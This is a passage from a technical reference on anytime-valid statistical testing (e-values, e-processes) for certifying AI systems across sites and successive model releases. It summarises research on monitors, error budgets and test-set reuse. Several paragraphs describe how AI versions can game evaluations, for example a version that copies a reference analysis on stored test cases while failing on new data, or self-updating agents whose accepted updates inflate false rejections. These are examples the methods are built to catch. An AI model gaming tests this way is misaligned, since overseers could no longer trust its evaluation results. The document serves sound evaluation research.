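The mixture does much better than the half-and-half rule when four sites are clean, because the half-and-half rule has no term for a product of four. If only one site is clean, the average grows fastest of the four rules. Dubey and Huo prove more generally that the average has the highest guaranteed growth when the tester knows only that at least one stream supplies evidence.

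They also simulated ten streams of normally distributed data and set a separate threshold for each rule to keep the error at 5%. The table gives the median number of rounds each rule took to reject the intersection null.

| Streams that supply evidence | Average | Product | Subset mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | usually never | 46 |
| 7 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 |

With three or fewer such streams, the product reached its threshold within 2,500 rounds in under 28% of runs. The choice of weights also affects speed. The default that Dubey and Huo recommend gives more weight to small subsets. For three streams, it puts 78% of the weight on single streams, 20% on pairs and 2% on all three. In the simulation, this default was 10 rounds faster than equal weights when one stream supplied evidence, but took 8 rounds instead of 3 when all ten did.

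Dubey and Huo applied the default weights to two pairs of older open language models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the best ending for a passage. They split the questions into ten groups and tested whether the larger model was more accurate. For one pair, the mixture needed 42% fewer scored questions than the average did to establish an improvement in at least one group, and for the other pair it needed 36% fewer.

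The product can support a claim about the fleet's average failure rate under the conditions given earlier, but the average and the mixture cannot. In the earlier example, site A never fails, site B fails in 2 of every 1,000 uses, and each runs 3,000 trials, so the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. With q = 0, site A's e-value is always 20.1, so the average of the two e-values is always at least 10, even though its expected value under the null should be at most 1.

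### Lower thresholds when testing has a fixed end

A threshold of 20 keeps the error rate within 5% even if the tester continues indefinitely. If the tester fixes a final trial in advance, a lower threshold may still keep the error rate within 5%. There is more room to lower the threshold if the e-value rises in large jumps, because it then tends to land well above the threshold when it crosses.

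Dubey and Huo used both effects in simulated basket trials, which test one treatment on several diseases at once. One design had ten disease groups with at most 31 patients each. The null response rate was 5% and the bet was on 25%, so each response multiplied a group's e-value by five. In this and two smaller designs, the probability of a false crossing at the standard threshold was only a third to two fifths of the permitted level. They calculated this probability exactly and so could lower the thresholds by 40–52%, which would lower a standard threshold of 20 to about 10 to 12.

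With these thresholds, the mixture reached its first correct rejection after fewer patient outcomes than a standard Bonferroni analysis at the planned interim checks. The median reduction was 31% across 41 simulated settings.

Safety tests have less to gain, because each clean trial raises the e-value by only about 0.1%, so it never jumps far past the threshold. A tester who bets q = t/10 and stops after at most 3,500 trials can succeed only with a perfect record. At a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 2,995 clean trials in a row is just under 5%. The tester can therefore lower the threshold to 14.8, which the e-value reaches after 2,995 clean trials instead of 3,327. With a limit of 6,000 trials, a record with one failure can also succeed, so the threshold can fall only to about 18. With q = 0, the threshold has to stay at 20 whether the limit is longer or shorter.

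Dubey and Huo warn that the lower threshold can become invalid if the order or number of observations changes from the plan, or if the streams depend on each other in ways the calculation left out. If testing runs past the planned end with a threshold of 10, the only general guarantee is an error rate of at most 10%. A tester who expects to extend the trial should keep the threshold at 20 from the start.

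### What other sites reveal about one site

Pooling evidence across sites can show sooner that at least one site is safe, but it cannot provide more information about a particular site than that site's own stream contains. Dubey and Huo prove this limit for every procedure that bounds the chance of wrongly declaring any site safe, whichever sites are actually safe.

If the sites are independent and the failure rates at all the other sites are held fixed, the other sites' data have the same distribution whether or not site A is safe. Those data therefore carry no information about site A and can only add randomness to a decision about it. For any deadline, the chance of correctly declaring site A safe cannot exceed that of the best 5% test on site A's data alone. Without randomization, such a test needs 2,995 trials at site A with no failures.

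Pooling can still reduce the penalty for testing many sites at once. With ten clean sites and q = 0, the Bonferroni rule requires an e-value of 200 from each site, which takes 5,296 trials per site. Closed testing, introduced earlier as a way to name safe sites, needs 2,995, because every group of sites then has an average e-value of at least 20. In simulations by Dubey and Huo in which every stream supplied evidence, the mean time to reject an individual null rose from 25.1 observations with two streams to 29.5 with twelve, compared with a rise from 32.1 to 46.0 under Bonferroni.

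When the evidence is concentrated in one stream, closed testing itself loses power. Dubey and Huo replayed data from a large randomised advertising experiment, split into ten groups of users. One group held 9% of the matched pairs but 74% of the net effect. Its own e-value reached 20 at round 2,943, but closed testing with either the mixture or the average didn't identify it until round 3,441. Closed testing with the product never identified any group.

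These results leave little room to reduce the number of trials for an operator who wants to show that every site is safe. When five sites have identical clean records, the smallest e-value equals the average, so both reach 20 after 2,995 trials per site, and the smallest supports this much stronger claim. A faster merging rule cannot reduce that number. The product supports the same claim after 599 trials per site, but only if all five sites share one failure rate.

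## Can running e-values from different sites be combined at any stopping time?

The average of several sites' e-values is valid however the sites are related, but only if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 when the tester stops. An e-process guarantees this only for stopping decisions based on its own filtration, the record of what is known at each moment. Testers usually build a site's e-process from that site's log alone, and this is called a local e-process. A central monitor sees every site's log and may learn from one site what is about to happen at another.

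### A monitor who sees one trial ahead

Suppose sites A and B run the same test cases in the same order through the same deterministic model, and B is always one case ahead. The model fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases, so the null hypothesis is true. Site A uses the bet q = 0, so each trial without a failure multiplies its e-value by 1/(1 − t) and the first failure reduces it to zero. This bet is fair at any stopping time chosen using only A's log.

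The monitor also sees B's log and therefore knows A's next outcome. The monitor stops just before A's first failure, or after n trials if A has not failed by then. The first failure comes at trial k with probability t(1 − t)^(k−1), and A's e-value just before it is 1/(1 − t)^(k−1). These multiply to t for every k, so the n possible positions of the first failure contribute nt. A clean run of n trials contributes (1 − t)^n × 1/(1 − t)^n = 1. Therefore,

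expected value of A's e-value when the monitor stops = 1 + nt.

With t = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the expected value is 4. The more cautious bet q = t/10 lowers it only to 3.3. Even if only one in ten of A's failures could be foreseen from B's log, the expected value with q = 0 would be 1.3.

Averaging reduces the excess but does not remove it. If four other sites have e-values that average exactly 1 when the monitor stops, the average of all five has an expected value of (4 + 4)/5 = 1.6.

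*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives a similar example with coin tosses. One stream shows the other's next toss, and a monitor who continues only when that toss will win ends with an expected e-value of 1.25 after at most two tosses. The problem disappears if both streams show the same toss at the same time, even though the streams are still identical. Averaging is valid under any dependence between simultaneous outcomes, but not when one stream gives advance information about another's later outcomes.

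### What the monitor can still conclude

In the example, A's e-value still has less than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, because Ville's inequality holds however the monitor stops. Wang and colleagues point out that the reciprocal of A's stopped e-value is still a valid p-value. Local e-processes are therefore enough for the Bonferroni rule and for the earlier test, in which we claim every site is safe once each site's e-value has reached 20.

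The error appears when the tester combines A's stopped value with other evidence. Suppose the tester multiplies it by the running e-value from a follow-up at an independent site, and testing there continues until the product reaches 20 or the site fails. If A's value is 5, the follow-up e-value has to reach 4, which happens about a quarter of the time under the null. In general, the chance of the product reaching 20 is about A's value divided by 20. A's value averages 4, so the procedure wrongly passes the system about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

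The e-BH procedure can list safe sites while limiting the expected share of listed sites that are not safe. Wang and colleagues show that this limit can also fail if a monitor applies the procedure to local e-processes and uses data from all sites to decide when to stop. The expected share may then be up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/G times the limit for G sites, or about 2.9 times for ten sites.

### When local e-processes are safe to combine

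If the sites are independent, each site's e-process remains valid for a monitor who sees the data from all sites. The other sites' logs then contain no information about site A's next outcome, so a bet that is fair given A's own log is also fair given all the logs.

Running e-values from dependent sites can also be combined at any stopping time if each new e-value is fair given the past of every site, the same condition that justified averaging within periods and multiplying across them. For the bets in this reference, every trial must have a failure probability of at least t given everything recorded so far at all sites. An outage that hits all sites in the same minute does not break this condition, but an attack that reaches B on Monday and A on Tuesday can, because seeing few failures at B on Monday makes failures at A on Tuesday less likely.

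Knowing the next input can give the monitor the same advantage, since an unusually hard prompt makes a failure more likely. Wang and colleagues allow the monitor to see upcoming inputs, but their e-values are valid for every possible input, which is usually not true of a bet on an overall failure rate.

Medicine has a similar problem in platform trials, which compare several treatments with one shared control group and add new treatments over time. A committee that sees the whole trial may stop one comparison because of results in another. de Heide (2026), in *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence*, warns that an e-process valid only for one treatment's data may no longer be valid after such a decision. For a simple model with normally distributed outcomes, de Heide constructs e-processes that are valid given the whole trial's history.

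### Two tests on one data stream

The same problem can arise with a single data source if an e-process uses only part of the data. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2026) consider a portfolio manager who tests whether days of high market volatility occur at random, that is, independently and with a constant probability. One e-process, based on universal inference (a general form of likelihood ratio), is good at detecting dependence on the previous day, and the other, a conformal test martingale, at detecting sudden changes in the rate.

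The conformal process scores each day by how unusual it is compared with earlier days, and bets on the scores. If the days are random, the scores are too, so the bets are fair to someone who sees only the scores, but they may not be fair to the manager, who sees the days themselves.

Choe and Ramdas simulated 10,000 random sequences in which 30% of days had high volatility, and stopped each one after the first five calm days in a row. When stopped, the conformal process averaged 1.39 and the universal inference process averaged 0.25. The mean of the two is below 1 only because the universal inference process averaged so far below 1, and it could exceed 1 under another stopping rule.

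### Adjusting the running maximum

Their remedy is to apply an adjuster to the local e-process before averaging. An adjuster is an increasing function A, defined for values of 1 and above, that satisfies

∫₁^∞ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1.

The tester applies the adjuster to the running maximum, the highest value the e-process has reached so far. For example, A(x) = c × x^(1−c) is an adjuster for any c between 0 and 1. With c = 1/2, a maximum of 400 becomes ½ × √400 = 10.

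This works because, under the null, an e-process reaches x with probability at most 1/x. In the worst case the probability is exactly 1/x, so the maximum has density 1/x², and the integral above is the expected value of the adjusted maximum. The adjusted maximum never falls, so its value when the monitor stops cannot exceed its final value, whatever information the monitor used. In the example with sites A and B, the adjuster with c = 1/2 reduces the expected value from 4 to 0.89. In the volatility simulation, Choe and Ramdas used a different adjuster, which reduced the conformal process's average from 1.39 to 0.60.

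The table shows what several adjusters cost a site with no failures and the bet q = 0.

| Adjuster | Result for a maximum of 20 | Result for a maximum of 400 | Maximum needed to reach 20 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 400 | 20 | 2,995 |
| 0.2 × x^0.8 | 2.2 | 24.1 | 316 | 5,754 |
| √x − 1 | 3.5 | 19 | 441 | 6,086 |
| (x − 1 − log x)/(log x)² | 1.8 | 10.9 | 947 | 6,851 |
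| ½ × √x | 2.2 | 10 | 1,600 | 7,375 |

The tester must choose the adjuster before seeing the data. Choe and Ramdas recommend the logarithmic one as a default because it eventually exceeds c × x^(1−c) for any fixed c. But it overtakes 0.2 × x^0.8 only at maximums above ten billion, so that advantage doesn't matter at a threshold of 20.

Only the local e-processes need adjusting. The tester can then average them with e-processes that are already valid for the monitor, using weights fixed in advance. The adjuster may be unnecessary for a yes-or-no decision. With five clean sites, the Bonferroni rule can establish that at least one is safe after 4,603 trials per site, fewer than with any adjuster in the table. An adjuster is useful when the tester needs an e-value to merge with other evidence.

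Adjusters came from work on option pricing and betting, where they insured against losing money already won. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that a tester never regrets collecting more data if the adjusted value cannot fall. For a deployed system, the adjusted value keeps the evidence from a long clean record after a single failure, but it also stays high if the system starts to fail often.

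Choe and Ramdas tested the method on the S&P 500 share index from 2019 to 2023. The universal inference process rose around March 2020, when the pandemic began, and the adjusted conformal process rose in early to mid-2022. The average of the two rose in both periods.

### Why the cost is hard to avoid

Choe and Ramdas prove that an increasing function of the running maximum must be an adjuster if it makes *every* e-process valid for monitors with more information. The example with sites A and B shows why. The monitor stops just before the first failure, when A's e-value is always at its maximum, and that maximum reaches x with probability close to 1/x. The expected value of any function of the maximum is therefore close to the integral in the definition of an adjuster. With no adjustment, the function is x itself, and the excess of about 3 in the example is the integral of 1/x from 1 to 20,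 which is log 20.

The theorem covers only functions of the running maximum that must work for every e-process. A tester who knows how information passes between the sites may find a method that loses less evidence. Ramdas and Wang note that many basic questions about filtrations remain open.

### Delayed verdicts

The tester often learns whether the system failed only after someone reviews the case. If the delay has nothing to do with the outcome, the tester can bet on verdicts in the order they arrive. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) gives a method for monitoring question-answering systems that covers late verdicts, as long as the system does not change in the meantime.

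But failures may take longer to confirm than clean cases. Suppose a site runs 100 trials a day, clean verdicts arrive immediately and failures take 60 days to confirm. A tester who counts verdicts as they arrive will reach an e-value of 20 in about a month, even if the system fails in 1 of every 100 uses. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a related problem in experiments where the treatment affects how long outcomes take to arrive. The treatment then changes which outcomes are available on a given date, which invalidates most anytime-valid methods.

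Counting cases in order of use and pausing at the first missing verdict does not solve the problem, because a case that is still pending after later ones have cleared is probably a failure. A monitor who stops there keeps the e-value from just before that case, as in the example with sites A and B, and the expected value can again be as high as 1 + nt.

The tester can avoid this by counting every trial that ran before the decision to stop and waiting for all outstanding verdicts before calculating the e-value. If it is below 20, testing can resume.

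Another option is to assume the worst about pending cases. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) does this for systems that a language model scores and humans sometimes audit. The method widens its confidence limits enough to cover any outcome of the pending audits, so the limits stay valid even if the delay depends on the outcome. For a failure rate near 1 in 1,000 and the bet q = t/10, counting two pending cases as failures cancels the evidence from about 5,100 clean trials, so waiting for their outcomes is usually better.

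Verdicts can overlap even when they all take the same time to arrive. Choe and Ramdas discuss forecasts made two days ahead, where Monday's forecast has not been scored when Tuesday's is due. They keep one e-process for odd days and one for even days, then adjust both and average them. A safety team whose outcomes take a week to appear could do the same with seven e-processes.

### Different clocks and shared summaries

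Suppose site A reports its e-value after every 500 trials, but its staff phone the monitor as soon as something fails. The monitor can stop at once and use the last report, which does not include the failure. With q = 0 and six reporting periods, the expected value at that moment is 3.36. The monitor should instead wait for A's next report or apply an adjuster to the highest value A has reported.

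If two sites run the same test cases at different speeds, the slower site has to skip every case the faster one has already run, placing no bet on it. A tester who skipped only the cases that had failed at the faster site would be certain to reach an e-value of 20 eventually, however unsafe the system.

Some sites cannot share their logs for privacy reasons, but an adjuster needs only each site's running maximum. If the e-processes are valid given the past data from all sites, the monitor can average their current values without adjustment. Sharing less information with the monitor does not by itself make a local e-process safe, because staff who have seen the full logs may still influence when testing stops.

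Dubey and Huo run a single e-process at a central hub instead of local ones at each site. In their system, several sites with private document collections score a list of candidate answers and send only compressed scores to the hub, which returns a set of answers. The e-process is based on bets about whether that set contains the correct answer. The hub fixes each bet before the next question arrives, and the bet must be fair given everything known by then. The e-process is therefore valid for the hub from the start and needs no adjuster.

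### Sites that open later

If a monitor averages e-values over whichever sites are open, the expected average can exceed the limit of 1 even if every e-process is valid. Suppose the first site's e-value becomes 2 or 0 with equal probability. The monitor stops if it is 2, and otherwise waits for a second site to open with its starting value of 1, which raises the average to 0.5. The expected average when the monitor stops is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25.

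The monitor should set aside a share of the starting money for each future site and count it as cash until the site opens. With half in reserve, the two results are 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1. De Heide proves that, for a broad class of rules that must stay consistent as hypotheses are added, the weights must come from one fixed sequence with a finite sum. An unlimited number of sites therefore cannot all have the same weight. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and all other sites stay at 1, the first site needs an e-value of 39 to bring the total to 20, while the third needs 153.

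## Does evidence about an earlier model version count for a later one?

A tester can multiply e-values across releases, even though developers use the results of each release to build the next. This works as long as each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 if its release is unsafe, given everything before it. The null hypothesis is that *every* release was unsafe, so a large product is evidence only that at least one release was safe, and that release may already be out of service.

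Suppose two earlier releases ran 2,000 trials each and the current one has run 50, with no failures in any of them. With the bet q = 0, their e-values are 7.40, 7.40 and 1.05, and the product is about 57.5. If the current release fails in 1 of every 100 uses, it still has a 61% chance of getting through 50 trials without a failure, and a tester who reads the product as evidence about the current release would then pass it.

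A provider can also update a hosted model without announcing it or changing the model's name. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, count such an update as a new version, along with every edited prompt, upgraded tool and changed threshold. A log of 3,000 clean trials under one name may therefore come mostly from a model that is no longer running.

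### Assuming that the failure rate has not risen

To count evidence about an earlier version toward a later one, a tester needs a bridge assumption, which is a stated link between the two versions. The simplest is that all releases have the same failure rate, but it is enough to make the weaker assumption that the current release fails no more often than either of the earlier two. Under that assumption, if the current release were unsafe, the earlier two would have been unsafe as well, so the product of 57.5 is valid evidence that the current release is safe.

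Updates can have large side effects, even though developers usually intend a new release to be at least as good as the old one. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, warn that an update can silently change validated behaviour, and that successive releases can drift even as their overall capability improves. Sun, Zeng and Wang cite an agent that tests scientific hypotheses and was meant to reject a true null hypothesis at most 10% of the time. When researchers replaced its language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5, its estimated rate of false rejections on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78%.

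A tester could check the assumption by running both releases on the same inputs and counting those on which only the new one fails. If the two releases are equally good, a 5% test has at most a 5% chance of showing that the new one is no worse, however much data the tester collects, because equality is on the boundary of the null hypothesis. The tester therefore has to allow a margin. With a margin of 1 in 2,000, the check requires 5,990 inputs with none on which only the new release fails, and someone has to judge the outcome of each. Testing the new release directly requires only 2,995 trials without a failure, so the check takes more work than it saves.

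Finding no difference in a small sample is not enough to support the assumption, as the 61% chance above shows. The assumption is useful only if supporting it takes less work than judging outcomes. For example, an engineer may know that the update changed nothing that could affect the outputs, or the tester may be able to compare the two versions' outputs without judging them.

### Bounding how often the outputs differ

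When a new release fails on some input, there are two possibilities. Either the old release gives the same output and fails too, or the two outputs differ. Therefore,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate at which the outputs differ.

If the new release is unsafe, the two terms on the right add up to at least 1 in 1,000, so at least one of them is 1 in 2,000 or more. The tester can collect an e-value against each of these possibilities and use the smaller one, which is valid for the same reason as the minimum across sites. With q = 0, both e-values reach 20 after 5,990 trials of the old release without a failure and 5,990 inputs on which both releases give the same output. The inputs need no labels, because the tester only has to check whether the outputs match.

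The tester must fix the split before looking at either record, because picking the most favourable split afterwards raises the error limit from 5% to 10%. An uneven split can make sense if the old release has a long record, since it leaves more of the 1 in 1,000 for disagreements.

If the old trials and the new comparisons are independent, the tester can instead use the smallest product of the two e-values over all possible splits, as Spertus and colleagues do for averages across sites. The tester then doesn't have to choose a split and needs only 2,995 clean old trials and 2,995 matching pairs.

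The bridge also works with several old releases. In the opening example, neither earlier release has enough evidence on its own, but together they have 4,000 clean trials. If all three releases gave the same output on 2,995 fresh inputs, the evidence that the current release is safe would reach an e-value of 20 without any new labels.

The method has three requirements:

- The comparison inputs must come from the same kind of use as the old trials. If users have started to ask harder questions, the old failure rate may be out of date, and two releases that agree may both be wrong more often.
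- Identical outputs must receive identical verdicts. This works for a system that approves or refuses a loan, but much less well for one that writes essays. Two essays almost always differ in wording, so the bound on the new failure rate would be close to 1.
- The update must be small. With a limit of 1 in 2,000 on disagreement, even a harmless update can fail to qualify.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) measured how often classifiers changed their predictions after seven kinds of harmless update, such as retraining with a new random seed or storing the weights at lower precision. The typical rate ranged from about zero to about 3 in 1,000, depending on the kind of update.

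### Labelling only the disagreements

If the two releases' outputs differ too often for the simple bound, the tester can check which differences affect the failure rate. Only the inputs on which the releases disagree need labels, because the others contribute nothing to the difference in failure rates. Balachandran built a protocol called DISCERN on this principle. Both models process the same live traffic, and the protocol tracks an interval for the disagreement rate that stays valid however often the operator checks it. If the upper end of the interval falls below the allowed increase in errors, the update passes without any labels.

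Otherwise, DISCERN draws a random sample of the disagreements to label. It divides each labelled result by its probability of selection, so that the weighted average matches the true difference in error rates. An automated judge can set these probabilities to favour suspicious cases. The result remains valid even if the judge is adversarial, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of selection and the choice does not depend on the outcome. Selecting a case because a user complained about it would break the second condition.

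Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and updated models. Most were classifiers built on fixed text, document or image features, and 70 were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The main tests allowed an increase in errors of up to 1 percentage point:

- Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% needed no labels at all.
- In the 163 audits with a disagreement rate above 1%, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same method labelled all traffic.
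- The protocol detected 651 of 660 updates that raised the error rate by at least 2 points, and it raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

These savings are for a tolerance of 1 in 100, ten times the failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Balachandran proves that the number of labels needed grows with the ratio of the disagreement rate to the tolerance, and with the square of that ratio when disagreement is common. Tightening the tolerance to 1 in 2,000 could therefore multiply the number of labels by between 20 and 400. The relative saving over labelling everything would remain, because labelling everything would also take more labels.

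The guarantee does not cover open-ended text that a person or model has to judge. Balachandran extends the theory to losses that change smoothly with a model's numerical score, but leaves judged text as an open problem. The experiments also include no models trained on human preferences. DISCERN therefore can't yet be used to carry evidence from an earlier version to a later one for chatbots and many agents. It could still work for narrow decisions within these systems, such as whether to call a particular tool, if identical decisions always count as equally right or wrong.

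### Using old data to set the bet

The tester can use data from the old release to choose the bet for the new one without any bridge assumption, as with successive sites. The new e-value is valid however the two releases are related, provided that only trials of the new release count towards it.

Suppose earlier releases failed twice in 20,000 uses, so the tester bets q = t/10. If the new release has the same failure rate, its e-value reaches 20 after about 4,470 trials on average. A tester who knew nothing about earlier releases and chose q = t/2 would need about 6,950.

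A misleading record from the earlier version reduces the test's power, but the test remains valid. Suppose the new release is still safe but fails in 1 of every 2,000 uses. The e-value from the bet q = t/10 then tends to shrink and may never reach 20, while the bet q = t/2 would reach 20 after about 19,500 trials. Splitting the starting money equally between the two bets limits the damage from a wrong guess. If the new release never fails, the combined e-value reaches 20 after 3,884 trials, compared with 3,327 for q = t/10 alone.

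### Approving one release after another

An operator that releases often may want to claim that no unsafe release will *ever* pass. Testing each release at the 5% level does not support this claim. If every proposed release is unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes exceeds one half after 14 releases. Sun, Zeng and Wang calculate that even with a 0.5% level, this happens after 139 releases.

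The minimum rule needs no correction for the number of sites, because one site with weak evidence blocks the whole claim. But when a release fails its test, the developer can propose another, and each attempt is a new chance for an unsafe release to pass.

The usual solution is to divide a fixed error budget among all future releases. Release r can receive a share proportional to 1/r². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, a total budget of 5% gives release r an error limit of 0.05 × 6/(π²r²), and its e-value must reach the reciprocal of that limit. The chance of ever approving an unsafe release is then at most the sum of the shares, 5%, even if each release depends on all earlier results. The table shows how much more evidence this requires with q = 0 and no failures.

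| Release | Error limit | Threshold for the e-value | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 32.9 | 3,492 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 132 | 4,878 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 822 | 6,709 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 3,290 | 8,095 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 329,000 | 12,698 |

The threshold rises quickly, but the number of trials needed grows only with its logarithm, so release 100 needs fewer than four times as many trials as the first. A team that knows it will make at most ten attempts can instead give each one a limit of 0.5%, which takes 5,296 clean trials per attempt.

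The count must include rejected releases. If only approved releases used up the budget, a developer could resubmit an unsafe system at the same error limit until it passed.

#### Small increases that add up

An error budget limits wrong verdicts, but a series of correct verdicts can still let performance decline gradually. Suppose each release is allowed a failure rate up to 1 in 2,000 higher than that of the release before it. After ten correct approvals, the failure rate could have risen by as much as 10 in 2,000. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests either comparing every release with one fixed reference or keeping a running total of the increases allowed so far. Balachandran's error budget for a series of updates limits the chance of approving any update that exceeds its own tolerance. It does not stop the tolerated increases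 from adding up, although Balachandran describes it as ruling out such a decline.

A fixed reference works well with the disagreement bound. Suppose a tester uses half of the 5% budget to show that one reference release fails in fewer than 1 in 2,000 uses, which takes 7,376 trials without a failure. The tester divides the other half among later releases, giving release r a share proportional to 1/r², and checks that each differs from the reference on fewer than 1 in 2,000 inputs. The tenth release then needs 17,580 matching pairs but no new labels. The reference remains useful only while releases stay close to it, so after a substantial change the tester has to establish a new reference.

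#### A test with self-updating analysts

Sun, Zeng and Wang tried a shrinking error budget on AI agents that analyse data and decide whether to reject a null hypothesis. They consider a version unacceptable if it rejects true null hypotheses too often (the target is at most 5%). Their method, continual validation, freezes each proposed version, then simulates new datasets in which the null hypothesis is true. The version goes into use only if an upper confidence limit on its false rejection rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario.

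The scenarios do not have to share the error budget, because a version must pass all of them. The budget across versions totals 0.5%. Together, the two limits keep the chance of a false rejection in any one decision to at most 5%.

The researchers also run a fixed reference analysis on the same simulated datasets and count only the changes from its decisions. At a false rejection rate of 4%, this reduces the number of simulated studies needed per scenario from 28,008 to 1,414 for a first update that never adds a rejection.

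One agent decided whether two drug products deliver the active substance to the body the same way, and the other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times for each method. The table shows how many runs ever deployed a version with a false rejection rate above 5%.

| Rule for accepting updates | Drug comparisons | Product launches |
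|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Accept if detection of real effects improves | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Test on the same simulated studies every time | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Choose from a menu tested once at the start | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Among the versions accepted because they showed an improvement, the worst rejected true null hypotheses 82% of the time. Continual validation retained 82% and 96% of the power of an ideal rule that accepted only valid improvements. The fixed menu retained 52% and 80%, because it could not include decision rules that the developer model produced later.

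Reusing the same simulated studies worked for product launches because every harmful update happened to go wrong in a scenario those studies covered. In the drug comparisons, harmful updates went wrong in scenarios the studies didn't cover. Continual validation's guarantee is similarly limited to the scenarios it simulates. In 690 other drug scenarios, the rate for the versions it accepted exceeded 5% at most 24 times and was never higher than 5.8%.

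Simulation makes fresh data easy to get in this setting. But a tester of a deployed AI system usually has to find thousands of new cases for each release and judge the outcomes, and so is strongly tempted to keep using the old ones.

### Reusing a test set

Once developers have seen how a release performed on a set of test cases, results on the same cases may no longer be evidence about the next release. Sun, Zeng and Wang give the extreme example of a version that copies a good reference analysis on every stored case and rejects the null hypothesis on all others. It passes every test on the stored cases, but its false rejection rate on new data can be 100%.

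Less deliberate tuning causes problems too. *PACE* (2026) compares two ways to accept successive edits to an AI agent. When the agent accepted every apparent gain, between 33% and 53% of the edits were false improvements. A betting test accepted the one real improvement and no false ones.

A test set can be reused for many rounds if each round reveals very little about it. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the developer learns only whether each candidate was promoted, not its scores or individual results, so the next candidate can depend on the test set only through the list of past decisions. For any particular list, the candidate would be the same whatever the test cases were, so testing it on them is fair. The method, called REUSE, divides the error budget among all the lists that could occur.

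With one candidate per round, the error limit in round r after m promotions is

0.05 × 1/[r(r + 1)] × 1/[(m + 1)(m + 2)] ÷ (number of ways to place m promotions in r − 1 rounds).

In the first ten rounds, the limit is strictest in round ten after five promotions. The number of ways is then 126, so the limit is about 1 in 11.6 million. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a release needs about 16,300 clean cases to meet that limit, so a single set of that size could serve all ten rounds. Ten fresh sets on the 1/r² schedule would take about 65,000 cases. But each release has to run on the whole reused set, which makes about 163,000 trials over ten rounds. Reuse therefore takes fewer test cases but more trials, which helps if cases are scarce and grading is automatic.

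In each of 200 rounds of the paper's experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a system that classifies land by forest type. Under other rules for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of promotions were not real improvements. REUSE had no false promotions, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. In practice, it is difficult to keep the failed cases secret because developers normally want to read them in order to fix them, and the guarantee no longer holds once they do.

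Reusing a test set is less of a problem if the claim concerns only that test set. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, compare models by their average scores on a fixed benchmark over repeated runs. The only randomness is in the models' answers and the grading, so every complete run adds evidence about performance on those questions, but not on unseen ones. The runs must also be independent, and Gao, Zhang and colleagues warn that different random seeds do not guarantee this if runs share a cache or an evaluator.

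#### When selection bias makes a test stricter

Developers often score several models on one validation set, keep the best and train an update of it. The winner's score is probably inflated by luck, so the standard advice is to discard the set and compare the winner with its update on fresh cases. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the set can be safe for testing whether the update is more accurate than the winner. The winner's inflated score on that set makes it harder to beat, so the bias works against approving the update.

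Their proof considers the cases that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the update is no better, it is the correct one in each such case with probability at most one half. Changing one of these cases from favouring the winner to favouring the update takes a point from the winner on the validation set, which makes it less likely to have won. Given that it did win, a large number of cases favouring the update is therefore less likely, so the false approval rate stays within 5%.

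The proof requires several conditions:

- The cases are independent draws from one distribution, and each answer is simply right or wrong.
- The developer uses the same scoring for selection and for the comparison, and keeps the model with the highest score, with a fixed rule for ties.
- The developer fixes the training recipe and data for each possible update without using the validation set.

The models may succeed and fail together in any pattern, but the developer must not use the validation set to choose among updates. Chen and Li construct an example with 19 cases and two updates that are no better than the original. Each update would pass 2.8% of the time if tested alone, but the higher-scoring of the two passes 5.3% of the time.

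Reuse can double the number of comparisons for the same effort, because the old model's answers are already recorded. With a limit of 256 new answers, it allows 256 comparisons instead of 128. Chen and Li tested this in 112 groups of models, half with training designed to help and half with training likely to cause forgetting or overfitting. Their method, which adds fresh cases when the limit on new answers allows, approved 48 of the 56 helpful updates and one of the other 56, and that one did turn out to be more accurate. A well-calibrated test on fresh cases alone approved 49 of the helpful updates and none of the others, so reuse had no clear advantage in accuracy. Reuse did better in an earlier set of 112 updates with a smaller average gain, approving 99 compared with 86 for the test on fresh cases alone.

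This protection does not cover a claim that the update fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. The winner's record tends to overstate its safety, and an update tested on the same cases may benefit from some of the same luck. In Chen and Li's two main experiments, the updates scored about half a percentage point higher on the reused cases than on new ones, a gap five times the 1 in 1,000 threshold. The guarantee also covers only one update, so a developer who repeats the procedure for every release still needs an error budget.

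## How can benchmarks, adversarial tests and field records be combined?

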